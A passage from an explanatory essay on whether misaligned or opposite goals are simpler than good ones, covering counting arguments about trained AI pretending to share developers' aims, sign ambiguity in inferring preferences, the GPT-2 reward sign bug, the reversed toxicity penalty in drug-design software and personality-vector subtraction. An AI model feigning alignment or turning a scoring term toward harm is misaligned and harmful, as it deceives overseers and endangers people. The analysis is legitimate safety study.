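| Opposes all ten | about 10⁻²³ |

The 0.99 is invented, but the last two rows are equal whatever value is used in its place, as long as favouring and opposing are equally likely. In this model, most goals have nothing to do with human values, and almost none are good or the opposite of good.

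The second row is a reason not to assume that every future without human values is merely empty. An agent that doesn't have the goal −U can still cause suffering as a side effect. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) describes a risk that space colonisation, by humans or by misaligned AI, produces suffering on a cosmic scale. Such a future could be far worse than one full of paperclips. Estimating its likelihood requires knowing which processes create suffering and how useful they are to agents with other goals. The description length of −U does not provide this information.

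### Whether any measure is the right one

All these results depend on a measure, and there are many to choose from. *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns a circle, an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on it, and a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how the chord is chosen. It is 1/3 if one picks the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. Each method spreads probability evenly over something different, and calling the chord "random" does not determine which method to use.

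The share of goals that are good also depends on whether one spreads probability evenly over rankings of outcomes, favourite outcomes, programs or the weights of a neural network. For outcomes, the default distribution seems less arbitrary, because there is a fact about what happens if nobody acts. But a commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that finding this distribution is the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and the quality of a measure of optimisation depends on how well its probabilities represent this difference.

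Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object to the argument that trained AI systems will probably pretend to share their developers' aims because many more goals are compatible with pretending than with sincerity. They argue that the same reasoning wrongly predicts that a network trained on 992 examples of four-digit addition will fail on new problems. There are 100 million possible problems, and almost every function that fits the 992 examples gives wrong answers to most of the others, yet in practice such networks generalise. This can't be explained by bad solutions being out of reach, because Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data, and these networks often lay close to the ones that ordinary training finds.

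Ben Goertzel had made a simpler version of the objection in a dialogue that *[draft] Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default* quotes. When told that a mind picked at random would almost certainly be unfriendly, he replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind.

The best reply comes from a commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety*, who accepts that we are uncertain about the right measure but argues that the choice hardly matters, because friendly goals have a tiny share on almost any measure unless someone has put a lot of specific information into it. The author answers that this is only "a counting argument about counting arguments" and has the same weakness, since it assumes a way to count measures.

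However, the reply has a version that doesn't count measures at all. Let Q be any measure over goals that a computer can sample from, and let K(Q) be the length of the shortest program that does the sampling. Coin flips produce this program with a probability of about 2 to the power −K(Q), and further coin flips then supply the randomness it needs. A random program therefore samples from Q at least that often. So, if we count all programs for each goal, any set of goals G satisfies

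weight of G under the simplicity prior ≥ 2^(−K(Q)) × (probability of G under Q),

up to a constant factor. Suppose that good goals have a total weight of 2⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰ under the simplicity prior. A measure that gives them an even chance must then take about 1,000 bits to describe, and one that takes only 100 bits can give them a probability of no more than about 2⁻⁹⁰⁰. The choice among short measures therefore makes little difference to whether good goals are rare.

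A critic could object to this argument on two grounds. First, the inequality assumes that good goals are rare under the simplicity prior, which is the complexity of value thesis itself and which nobody has proved. Second, the process that produces a real agent's goals need not have a short description. A thousand bits are only 125 bytes, far less than a page of text, so a training process could easily contain that much information about human values. Whether the information ends up in the agent's goals depends on the process. *Counting arguments in ai safety* gives the example of legs. Among all DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would produce one with legs, but it is not hard to find a selection process that makes legs common.

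Small changes to a training process can greatly change which goal an agent learns. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent was trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand edge of a video game level. The agent learned to go right instead of to seek the coin. When the coin was moved to random positions in a couple of percent of the training episodes, the agent learned to seek it, although countless strange goals would also have fitted the new episodes.

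The inequality also applies to the negations of good goals. Their total weight is similar to that of the good goals, so a measure that makes them likely must also take about 1,000 bits to describe, minus c and a constant. "Most goals are not good" can therefore be true under every short measure, but "most goals are the opposite of good" can be true only under a measure that already contains detailed information about what is good.

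## Human assumptions about which goals are good

A simplicity prior gives no dependable reason to prefer a goal to its negation, and observing an agent's behaviour cannot settle which of the two it has without further assumptions. Someone who buys coffee every morning and never tea presumably prefers coffee, but this inference assumes that people tend to choose what they prefer. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that this assumption cannot be derived from behaviour and simplicity.

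### A planner and a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann divide the explanation of behaviour into two parts. A reward function R gives every action in every situation a score from −1 to 1. A planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy π, which is a rule for choosing actions. The planner contains all of a person's skills, biases and mistakes, so

p(R) = π.

To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they assume that the observer knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so further observation cannot help. The observer only has to find the p and R that produced π.

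Every planner p has a negated planner −p, which does with any reward function what p would do with the opposite one:

−p(R) = p(−R).

For example, if p chooses the action with the highest score, −p chooses the one with the lowest. When the negated planner receives the negated reward function, the two minus signs cancel:

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

The pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) therefore produce the same behaviour in every situation. Someone who likes coffee and chooses well buys coffee, and so does someone who hates coffee and always chooses the worst option.

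A chess program works the same way. It can score each legal move, with higher scores for moves that are more likely to win, and play the move with the highest score. Or it can negate all the scores and play the move with the lowest:

```
max(moves, key=score)
min(moves, key=lambda m: -score(m))
```

Both lines always select the same move, and they may be indistinguishable even in hardware. Computers usually store the sign of a score as a single bit, with 0 for plus and 1 for minus, but an engineer could build a chip with the opposite convention. A program that minimises negated scores on this chip could go through the same electrical states as one that maximises ordinary scores on a normal chip.

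### Comparing the complexity of the two pairs

The complexity of a pair, K(p, R), is the length of the shortest program that outputs both parts. Armstrong and Mindermann consider four operations that turn one pair into another with the same behaviour, including double negation, which turns (p, R) into (−p, −R). They call a programming language c-reasonable if none of the four adds more than c bits to the complexity of a pair. Whether c is low enough for the language to count as reasonable is a matter of judgment. They concede that a language built to favour a particular pair would not be reasonable.

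In a c-reasonable language, K(p, R) and K(−p, −R) differ by at most c bits, by the same argument that limited the difference between K(U) and K(−U).

The other three operations produce pairs that nobody would accept as an account of a person:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about a coffee drinker |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward function and follows π | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and drinks coffee by rule |
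| Picks the highest immediate score | 1 for doing what π does, 0 otherwise | Wants only to do whatever they already do |
| Picks the lowest immediate score | −1 for doing what π does, 0 otherwise | Wants to avoid everything they do and always fails |

These pairs are among the simplest that fit the behaviour. Running p on R gives π, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than π. Each pair in the table consists of π and a short addition.

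Hypotheses of "comparable complexity" can still have very different probabilities, because a simplicity prior turns a gap of c bits into odds of up to 2^c to one. The second line of the chess program is 14 characters, or 112 bits, longer than the first, so a simplicity prior over Python programs would strongly favour the first, but only because the example started from a score. Engineers often write programs that minimise a cost instead, and `min(moves, key=cost)` is one character shorter than `max(moves, key=score)`. Read literally as a planner and a reward function, the `min` line describes an agent that always picks its lowest-scoring move. People read it as a competent agent that dislikes costs, because they assume competence. A simplicity prior may well favour one sign, with no guarantee that it is the right one.

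Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any pair people would find reasonable is more complex than the three in the table. A reasonable pair has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for various goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers. The planner would have to include the strength of this effect for chocolate and for wine separately. People also disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so a reasonable pair contains information about both the person judging and the person they judge.

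This conjecture is open to doubt. If a brain produces behaviour by pursuing certain goals with certain biases, the shortest program for π might run the genuine planner on the genuine reward function. The pairs in the table all contain a program for π, so they could then be slightly longer than the genuine pair. The genuine pair may take millions of bits to describe, but so would π. Even if this objection succeeds, the negation of the genuine pair is still within c bits of it in length.

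Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function favors the pair with zero reward, and limiting only the complexity of the planner favors the pairs whose planners pick the highest or lowest immediate score. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered measures that count running time. The degenerate pairs remain among the simplest under these measures, provided that a planner can read the program for its reward function.

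### The cost of a wrong sign

Both pairs predict a person's behaviour equally well. The sign matters when someone combines the reward function with a better planner. For example, a household robot that inferred (−p, −R) and then competently maximised −R would throw away the coffee.

This is also why the result does not undermine Occam's razor in general. A physicist could add two cancelling minus signs to any theory, and the razor would not firmly exclude the longer version. But physicists use a theory as a whole, so the signs cancel in every prediction. Someone who infers a person's preferences in order to serve them, however, wants to keep R and replace p, which removes only one of the signs.

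The possible loss is large. An agent's regret is the gap between the highest total reward it could have obtained and the total it did obtain. Suppose that under R the best possible total is b, the worst is w, and the agent's policy earns v. Its regret is b − v. Under −R, the best possible total is −w and the agent earns −v, so its regret is v − w. The two regrets add up to b − w:

(b − v) + (v − w) = b − w.

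Therefore, whatever the agent does, at least one of the two regrets is at least (b − w)/2. If R is the reward function with the widest range between best and worst, this is half the largest possible regret. Armstrong and Mindermann take this lower bound from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who proved it for agents that receive a corrupted reward signal.

### Normative assumptions

People routinely judge what others want and when others act irrationally, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They propose finding a small set of such assumptions, building them into the system that infers preferences, and learning the rest from data.

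One candidate assumption is that people do better by their own standards than they would by acting at random. If (p, R) satisfies this, (−p, −R) does not, because a policy that beats random choice under R does worse than random choice under −R. The assumption also excludes the pair with zero reward, since every policy scores the same under it. It does not exclude a pair in which the person wants only to do whatever they already do. It can also mislead an observer who sees too little of someone's life. A compulsive gambler loses more money in a casino than someone who picks machines and leaves at random, but most people would not conclude that the gambler wants to lose money.

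Armstrong and Mindermann use a game of poker to illustrate another possible source of the sign. Alice has a full house, and only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat her. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and have judged from his confidence that he is probably ahead. The two reward functions are exact negatives in this situation, and neither version of Alice is a bad planner, but they estimate Bob's hand differently.

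Seeing Alice play when she knows Bob's hand would distinguish these two explanations, but not (p, R) from (−p, −R), which produce the same behavior in every situation. Looking inside Alice's head might distinguish that pair. If her algorithm estimates the chance of winning and calls when it is above one half, she seems to want money. If it calls when the chance is below one half, she seems to want Bob to win. But this requires knowing that a quantity in her brain represents the chance of winning rather than losing, which is again a question of sign.

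### Later work on inferring preferences

Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer reward functions from behaviour. Most of its methods assume that people are noisily rational, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes, and this assumption supplies the sign. A common version gives each action a probability proportional to e to the power Q, where Q is the action's value, including the rewards it leads to later. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), behaviour then reveals the differences between values but not the values themselves:

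ln (probability of a ÷ probability of b) = Q(a) − Q(b).

Suppose someone chooses coffee three times as often as tea. If choice probabilities are proportional to e to the power Q, where Q is the value of an option, then the value of coffee is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. If they are proportional to e to the power −Q, the same choices make the value of coffee lower by 1.1. Whether coffee gets the higher or lower value therefore depends on the sign assumed in the exponent.

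Under the usual assumption, the remaining ambiguity is mild. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that behaviour then determines the reward function up to a "potential" that depends only on the situation. Roughly, paying a person for entering a café and taking the money back when they leave, with an adjustment for the delay, does not change their choices. Such payments can turn R into −R only if R itself consists of payments that cancel this way, and such an R ranks all policies equally.

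Economists sometimes make an assumption about the reward instead and infer the person's beliefs. In an example from *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a player who is serving gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing. This directly assumes the sign of the reward, though few people would object to it. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that simplicity is not enough, and discusses learning the link between rewards and behaviour from cases where the reward is already known.

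Weaker assumptions about an agent reveal less about its preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent whose choices improve over time until it does almost as well as the best policy. Its behaviour reveals which action it prefers in each situation, but in general nothing about how it ranks the others. An observer can still tell that the preferred action is the best rather than the worst, because the agent is assumed to learn to do well. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that an observer who sees only a person's actions cannot separate their preferences from certain fixed distortions, and argues that the observer has to intervene. Intervening would not separate (p, R) from (−p, −R), however, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows how the person would respond.

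### What people expect of good and bad things

Besides assuming that others are competent, people have expectations about good and bad things. The density hypothesis, proposed by Christian Unkelbach and colleagues in 2008, holds that positive things resemble one another more than negative things do. Comfortable temperatures are similar, for example, while unpleasant ones include both freezing and scorching. *Is good more alike than bad?* (Jablonska, Falkowski and Mackiewicz, 2022) reviews the evidence. When people arrange words in space by similarity, they put positive words closer together. They also recognise positive words as positive more quickly, and they are worse at telling which positive words they have seen before.

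People also use positive words more often than negative ones. Garcia, Garas and Schweitzer (2011), in *Positive words carry less information than negative words*, studied 1,034 English, 2,902 German and 1,034 Spanish words that people had rated for pleasantness, with the ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The average rating in each list was close to 0, but weighting each word by its frequency on the web raised the average to 0.31 in English, 0.20 in German and 0.24 in Spanish. Frequencies from books gave similar but slightly weaker results. However, the vocabulary for bad things is more varied, according to earlier research that Jablonska and colleagues cite.

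Reviewers often describe bad things by negating good ones. *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews* (2021) found that even negative reviews contain more positive words than negative ones. They also contain more negations than positive reviews do, often attached to positive words, as in "not good". Taken literally, "not good" means anything other than good, not the opposite extreme, but reviewers use it for terrible restaurants as well as merely dull ones.

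### Good and bad politicians

Jablonska and colleagues found a pattern that seems to contradict the density hypothesis. They invented political candidates and scored each from −10 to +10 on six traits, including honesty and education. The candidates' total scores were −48, −24, 0, +24 and +48. The −24 candidate had the +24 candidate's trait scores with the signs reversed, and the −48 and +48 candidates were related in the same way. Each trait differed by four points between the +24 and +48 candidates, and also between the −24 and −48 candidates.

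In the first experiment, 42 people rated how similar each candidate was to an ideal or a bad politician. They rated the +48 candidate as clearly closer to the ideal than the +24 candidate, but saw no significant difference between −24 and −48. In the second, 100 people saw either the two good candidates or the two bad ones and rated them from 0 to 10:

| Candidate's total | Liking | Intention to vote for them | Similarity to an ideal politician |
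|---|---|---|---|
| +48 | 7.20 | 7.25 | 7.19 |
| +24 | 4.25 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| −24 | 1.04 | 0.80 | 1.42 |
| −48 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 1.38 |

When asked directly how alike the two candidates were, people rated the bad pair 6.24 out of 10 and the good pair 5.27, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

Part of this may be a floor effect, since a candidate who scores 1 out of 10 cannot fall much further. The third experiment reduced this problem by describing eight candidates in words, which produced less extreme ratings. Each of the 120 participants rated two candidates. Two extra flaws cut the intention to vote for a good candidate from 5.86 to 3.94. For a bad candidate, the drop from 2.10 to 1.83 was not significant. Two extra strengths made no significant difference to any candidate, which does not fit the first two experiments.

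The results are compatible with the density hypothesis if one separates the reasons for a rating from the rating itself. A corrupt politician and an incompetent one are bad in different ways, but a voter can give both a 1. The ratings in the table resemble the earlier function F, which gave the lowest score to every outcome that met five or fewer requirements. Someone who thinks about goals the way these participants thought about candidates would distinguish carefully between a good future and a better one, but treat everything below some standard as simply bad. This could help explain why people confuse "not good" with "the opposite of good". However, the experiments tested only fictitious politicians, and a voter choosing one candidate has little reason to rank those they would never vote for.

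### Why bad things attract more attention

People notice bad things more readily than good ones, remember them better and give them more weight in decisions. In *Valence Asymmetry in Cognition*, Freyer, Unkelbach and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to compare two explanations. The valence-driven explanation is that people attend to bad things because they are bad, a habit that evolved because bad things tended to affect survival more than good ones did. The distinctiveness-driven explanation is that people attend to whatever is unusual, and bad things are rarer and more varied. Under this second explanation, good things would get more attention if they were the unusual ones.

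The model describes someone who encounters one thing after another, such as dogs in a park. Each thing has a certain level of some property, such as aggressiveness, which determines the chance of surviving contact with it. Its valence is

(chance of surviving contact) − (chance of surviving without contact).

A thing is good if its valence is positive and bad if it is negative. The baseline is the chance of surviving without contact. Suppose someone has a 0.6 chance of surviving contact with a fairly aggressive dog. The dog is good if the baseline is 0.5 and bad if it is 0.8, so a change in the surroundings can reverse the sign of the dog's valence without any change in the dog.

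Freyer and colleagues show that concentrating on bad things is not always the best strategy. Suppose that half of all things are good, and that the chance of survival is 0.5 without contact, 0.75 after contact with a good thing, and 0.25 after contact with a bad one. If 90% of things make contact unless avoided, avoiding all the bad ones raises the chance of survival by about 11 percentage points, while seeking out all the good ones raises it by about 1. If only 10% make contact by themselves, the two figures swap. The model therefore supports the valence-driven explanation only if bad things were more powerful or contact was hard to avoid.

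The distinctiveness-driven explanation depends on two principles. Under the range principle, most properties are good at moderate levels and bad at both extremes, as with temperature. If moderate levels are also the most common, good things are both more frequent and more alike than bad ones. Under the Anna Karenina principle, named after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike, a thing is good only if all its properties are good. In the model, the chance of surviving contact with a thing depends only on its worst property, so a dog's soft coat does not make up for its aggressiveness.

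Earlier accounts treated the Anna Karenina principle as a consequence of the range principle. Freyer and colleagues show that the two are independent and that each alone makes good things more alike. The principles can also have opposite effects on how common good things are. If a property follows a bell curve and is good within one standard deviation of the average, 68% of things are good. If a thing must be good on ten such independent properties, about 2% of things are good.

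How rare good things are also depends on the baseline. They can be extremely rare by a fixed standard but common when judged against what is usual in the same world. Suppose each thing has ten independent properties, each equally likely to give any chance of survival between 0 and 1, and the chance of surviving contact with the thing is the lowest of the ten. With a baseline of 0.5, one thing in 1,024 is good. If the baseline is instead the average chance of surviving contact with the things around, it is 1/11, and 39% of things are good.

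### Do these assumptions match the world?

If the distinctiveness-driven explanation is right, people's expectations reflect how common and varied good and bad things really are. These expectations are then not a separate reason why bad goals seem simpler, and anyone who has already counted the sizes of the two sets should not count people's impressions as further evidence. If the valence-driven explanation is right, people would treat bad things differently even if good and bad things were equally common and varied, so their assumptions would be a separate source of asymmetry.

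*Emotional processing of sadness and disgust evoked by disaster scenes* presents the density hypothesis as a true property of the information people encounter. Freyer and colleagues are more cautious, because studies usually measure how similar things seem to people, not how similar they are, and nobody has objective data on how powerful good and bad things typically are or how often people encounter them. To separate the explanations, they propose a computer game in which objects fall towards a spaceship and the experimenter controls how common, harmful and unusual each kind of object is. If players concentrated on harmful objects even when these were common and ordinary, that would favour the valence-driven explanation.

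A third possibility is that people's experience is a biased sample of the world. Jablonska and colleagues explain that people avoid those who made a bad first impression, so they learn less about them. Suppose half the dishes in a town are good, and a diner eats each good dish ten times and each bad dish once. Ten out of every eleven meals will be good, though only half the dishes are. Word counts may have a similar bias. Garcia and colleagues suggest that people may mention pleasant things more often because it feels better and strengthens social ties, so how often a word appears is weak evidence of how common the thing is.

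### How many bits a concept takes

Expectations affect description length directly. The most efficient code for a set of messages gives a message of probability p about −log₂ p bits, so a concept that comes up one time in eight gets three bits and one that comes up one time in a thousand gets about ten. Familiar concepts therefore have short codes. The word frequencies that Garcia and colleagues report for English give these lengths:

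| Word | Pleasantness | Uses per million words | Code length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| party | 0.715 | 144.7 | 12.8 |
| sunrise | 0.715 | 6.8 | 17.2 |
| dead | −0.765 | 48.4 | 14.3 |
| distressed | −0.765 | 1.6 | 19.3 |

In English, the correlation between a word's pleasantness and its code length is −0.37, so pleasantness accounts for about 14% of the variation in code length. Other factors can outweigh pleasantness. In the table, for example, "dead" has a shorter code than "sunrise". Pleasant words also have only slightly fewer letters than unpleasant ones.

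On this evidence, good goals would tend to look slightly simpler than bad ones if people judged a goal's complexity by the length of its code. The impression that bad goals are simpler is easier to explain by the variety of bad futures, some of which have very short descriptions.

Code lengths of this kind say little about Kolmogorov complexity. If P is a probability distribution that a program can compute, and K(P) is the length of the shortest such program, then

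K(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + K(P) + a constant,

because a program can first describe P and then give the code for x. For the distribution in a person's head, K(P) may be enormous, since it includes everything the person needs to know to have the concepts at all. "Party" takes 12.8 bits for someone who already knows what a party is. A program that recognises parties from scratch would have to distinguish them from meetings and funerals, and would probably be longer than one that recognises sunrises, even though "sunrise" has the longer code.

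There is no matching limit in the other direction, so a goal can seem strange and complicated to people even when its K is low. For example, almost nobody wants to fill the universe with seventeen-sided polygons, which gives this goal a very long code under human expectations, but the program that recognises such a polygon is short.

The same is true of a goal and its negation. If people expect one agent in 100 to have the goal U and one in 10,000 to have −U, the codes take 6.6 and 13.3 bits. That gap measures what people expect of agents, and it could be any size without changing K(U) or K(−U). Familiarity with U even limits the complexity of −U. Since K(−U) is at most K(U) + c,

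K(−U) ≤ −log₂ P(U) + K(P) + a constant + c,

however improbable people find −U itself.

Human expectations can, however, supply the sign that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer lacks. If an observer believes that 999 people in 1,000 pursue their goals rather than systematically defeat them, the code for "competent" takes about 0.001 bits and the code for "anti-competent" takes about 10. The observer then prefers (p, R) to (−p, −R) by odds of 999 to 1, unless the difference in their program lengths outweighs this. The observer could not have derived these odds from the observed behaviour, but an observer that learns from what people write, as a language model does, can acquire the expectation from that writing.

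## What happens when the sign is flipped in trained systems

The constant bound covers programs that output a score. Trained systems usually output something else, such as a sentence or a chess move, so there may be no score to put a minus sign in front of. A language model, for example, gives every possible next word a probability. If it always chose the least probable word, it would produce gibberish instead of the opposite opinion. A system can still learn to pursue the reversed goal if the sign flips before or during training, but if the sign flips afterwards, the system keeps the skills and habits it learned for the original goal.

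### A sign error during training

A programming mistake at OpenAI reversed the goal of a language model during training. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) set out to train GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. Paid workers read continuations in sets of four and picked the best from each set. A second network, the reward model, was trained on these choices to give any continuation a score r. Training on two million passages then steered GPT-2 towards continuations with high scores.

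Training on a score alone ruins the language. When the researchers tried it with an automatic measure of positive sentiment, the model wrote strings of upbeat words such as "easily easily easily". They therefore added a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If ρ is the probability that the original model gives a text, and π is the probability that the model in training gives it, the full reward is

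R = r − β × log(π/ρ),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. A text that has become 100 times as probable as it was originally loses β × log 100.

Then a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues note that a reversed reward normally leads to gibberish, but this mistake reversed the penalty too. One can work out the effect in two steps. Reversing the whole reward gives

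−R = −r + β × log(π/ρ),

which pays the model for drifting away from natural text. Reversing the penalty as well gives

−r − β × log(π/ρ).

The penalty changed sign twice, so it worked as intended, but r changed sign only once. Training therefore pushed the model toward low scores while still encouraging natural English.

A small example shows how much the penalty matters. Suppose there are only three possible texts: a cheerful one that scores 1, a nasty one that scores −1 and gibberish that scores 0. Let β be 1. Under R, the best possible policy gives each text a probability proportional to ρ × e^(r/β), a formula given by Ziegler and colleagues. With the bug, the exponent becomes −r/β. Under −R, the best policy puts all its probability on a single text, and −R is highest when that text is very improbable under ρ.

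| What the model maximises | Cheerful text | Nasty text | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 60% | 40% | 0.0001% |
| r − log(π/ρ), as intended | 92% | 8% | below 0.0001% |
| −r − log(π/ρ), with the bug | 17% | 83% | below 0.0001% |
| −r + log(π/ρ), the exact negation | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The exact negation of the training reward would have produced a useless model. The offensive one came from reversing one of the two terms.

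Ziegler and colleagues call the result "maximally bad output". They had told the workers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even when it was cheerful, so the model quickly learned to write only explicit text, even after an innocent opening passage. This text was at the bottom of the reward model's scale, which is different from being the opposite of "happy", because a cheerful explicit text could score lower than a sad text that wasn't explicit.

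The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished. More human feedback would not have corrected the error, because each time a worker rejects a text, r falls and −r rises. Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any worker halt the training, just as workers at Toyota can pull a cord to stop the production line.

People on AI safety forums disagree about how relevant this bug is to more powerful systems. Some argue that developers would notice such an obvious error before releasing anything important. Others reply that organisations with careful staff and automated tests still have accidents, and that the sign could flip after release, for instance if a programmer reversed the meaning of a yes-or-no field in a database that the system keeps learning from.

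Many sign errors would not reverse the goal. If a website sorts comments by votes, reversing the sort order puts the most disliked comments at the top. But if the error makes upvotes count against a comment, as downvotes already do, comments with no votes come first. In a learning system, flipping the sign of the bonus for trying new things might stop the system from learning.

### A drug-design program with one reversed term

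In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported deliberately reversing part of the scoring in their drug-discovery software. The software proposes new molecules as possible medicines and scores them, with a penalty for predicted toxicity. To find out how easily someone could misuse such software, they turned the penalty into a reward. Within hours, the software proposed thousands of molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic.

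As with the OpenAI bug, only one part of the score changed sign. The program kept everything it had learned about what molecules look like, so its proposals remained plausible. The case also fits Yudkowsky's remark that any information sufficient to identify the best outcomes also identifies the worst. A program needs to predict toxicity well to avoid toxic molecules, and it can use the same predictions to find them.

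The result is a set of predictions, however, and nobody made the molecules to check them. Stańczak and Niazi (2026), in *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, warn that a molecule can satisfy a computer model and still be physically impossible or too hard to make. This limits designs for both medicines and poisons. The reversal made the program good at finding molecules with high toxicity scores, but those scores are only as reliable as the data behind them.

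### Reversing a system after training

In both cases, the system could adapt to the new goal, because GPT-2 was trained on the reversed reward and the drug-design program ran a new search. A commenter on an AI safety forum conjectures that flipping the sign in a finished system would work much less well.

The conjecture divides a trained system into a proposer, which suggests actions that look promising, and an evaluator, which predicts how well each would serve the goal. The evaluator outputs a score, so a minus sign reverses its ranking of the actions. The proposer is a large collection of habits that pick out the few actions likely to help. Reversing those habits makes the system avoid helpful actions, but most of the remaining actions achieve nothing in particular, and only a few serve the opposite goal.

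Suppose a system has 1,000 possible moves, of which 10 serve U, 10 serve −U and 980 serve neither. After training, 90% of the proposer's suggestions are moves that serve U, and the rest are spread evenly over the other 990 moves.

| Version of the system | Chance that a proposal serves the current goal | Proposals needed for a 90% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Original, pursuing U | 90% | 1 |
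| Evaluator reversed | 1 in 990 | about 2,280 |
| Evaluator reversed, proposer avoids its old favourites | 1 in 99 | about 230 |

The reversed system has almost the same description length as the original, but it needs far more time to do equally well. Under Levin's complexity measure, which also counts running time, the increase from 1 to 2,280 proposals would add about 11 bits, while flipping the sign of a utility function would add almost none. The constant bound therefore holds for the goal, but it doesn't guarantee that a system that pursues U competently can be easily converted into one that pursues −U equally well.

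The commenter extends the idea to mixed goals. Given three systems that maximise X, Y and Z, one could mix their proposals and weigh their evaluations to get a reasonable maximiser of 0.3X + 0.6Y + 0.1Z. Negative weights would still make sense for the evaluators but not for the proposers, so the system might walk into walls or jump off cliffs. A large model that has learned to imitate all three maximisers might therefore be close to a maximiser of a positive mixture and far from a maximiser of 0.3X − 0.6Y − 0.1Z.

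Whether a short change can produce an agent that competently pursues −U arguably depends on what counts as the system. If the system includes the training process, adding a minus sign to the training signal is such a change, though it requires a new training run.

The formula for the OpenAI bug, ρ × e^(−r/β), has the same two parts. The original model ρ proposes texts, and the reward model r evaluates them. Reversing r was enough to produce unpleasant texts because ρ was trained on a broad collection of web pages and books, so it already gave such texts some probability. If ρ had only ever produced cheerful text, there would have been little unpleasant text for the reversed r to favor.

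Even with a broad proposer, searching without retraining is slow. In the intended version of the task, Ziegler and colleagues let the average of log(π/ρ) reach 10, so a typical text became about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as probable as before. Imitating models this far from the original by drawing many texts from ρ and reweighting them would have taken too much computation. Starting from the finished, cheerful model would be harder still. Its probabilities would ideally contain the factor e^(r/β), so a reversal would have to multiply them by e^(−2r/β) to cancel the old preference and create the new one.

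### Subtracting a personality trait

Several groups have tried to change a language model's personality by adding or subtracting a vector. A personality is not a utility function, and these models have no separate evaluator, so these experiments test the conjecture only indirectly. They do show whether reversing a learned change produces the opposite behaviour.

*Personality Vector* (Sun, Baek and Kim, 2025) trained ten versions of the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 dialogues each. For each of the five traits psychologists often use to describe personality (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), one version learned to talk like someone high in the trait and another like someone low in it. Each version's personality vector is the change that training made to the model's weights. Adding the vector for high extraversion to the original model recreates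 the extraverted version. Subtracting it should create an introverted one, if reversing the change also reverses the trait.

Sun and colleagues put the questions of a personality test to the models in the form of an interview, and another language model rated the answers from 1 to 5:

| Trait | Original model | Trained to be high | "High" vector subtracted | Trained to be low | "Low" vector subtracted |
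|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 5.00 | 2.28 | 2.06 | 3.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 4.89 | 2.76 | 2.02 | 3.22 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 4.48 | 1.35 | 1.95 | 2.75 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.69 | 2.60 | 1.33 | 3.60 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 4.38 | 1.30 | 2.20 | 1.75 |

Subtracting a "high" vector lowered all five scores. Subtracting a "low" vector also left every score below the original model's, as the last column shows, although Sun and colleagues write that it raised them. If subtraction produced the opposite trait, these scores should have been higher than the original model's.

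A possible reason is that, in interviews after a subtraction, the models often gave disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings", which probably earn a low rating on most traits. This could also explain why subtracting high extraversion gave a lower score (1.35) than training the model to be introverted (1.95), even though denying that it has a personality doesn't make a model an extreme introvert.

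Sun and colleagues found that all ten vectors point partly in the same direction, including the "high" and "low" vectors of the same trait. Every version had also learned to chat like a person with feelings, so subtracting any of the vectors removes some of that ability. If this loss and the effect of the trait simply add up, both can be estimated from the table. For extraversion, the two subtractions average 2.05, which is 0.75 below the original model, and each result lies 0.70 from that average. The common loss is therefore about 0.75 and the effect of the trait about 0.70. For openness the figures are 1.38 and 0.58, and the common loss is the larger effect for all five traits. Subtracting "low" always gives a higher score than subtracting "high", so the trait does have a direction, but the experiment mainly shows the absence of a personality.

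### Vectors made from a contrast

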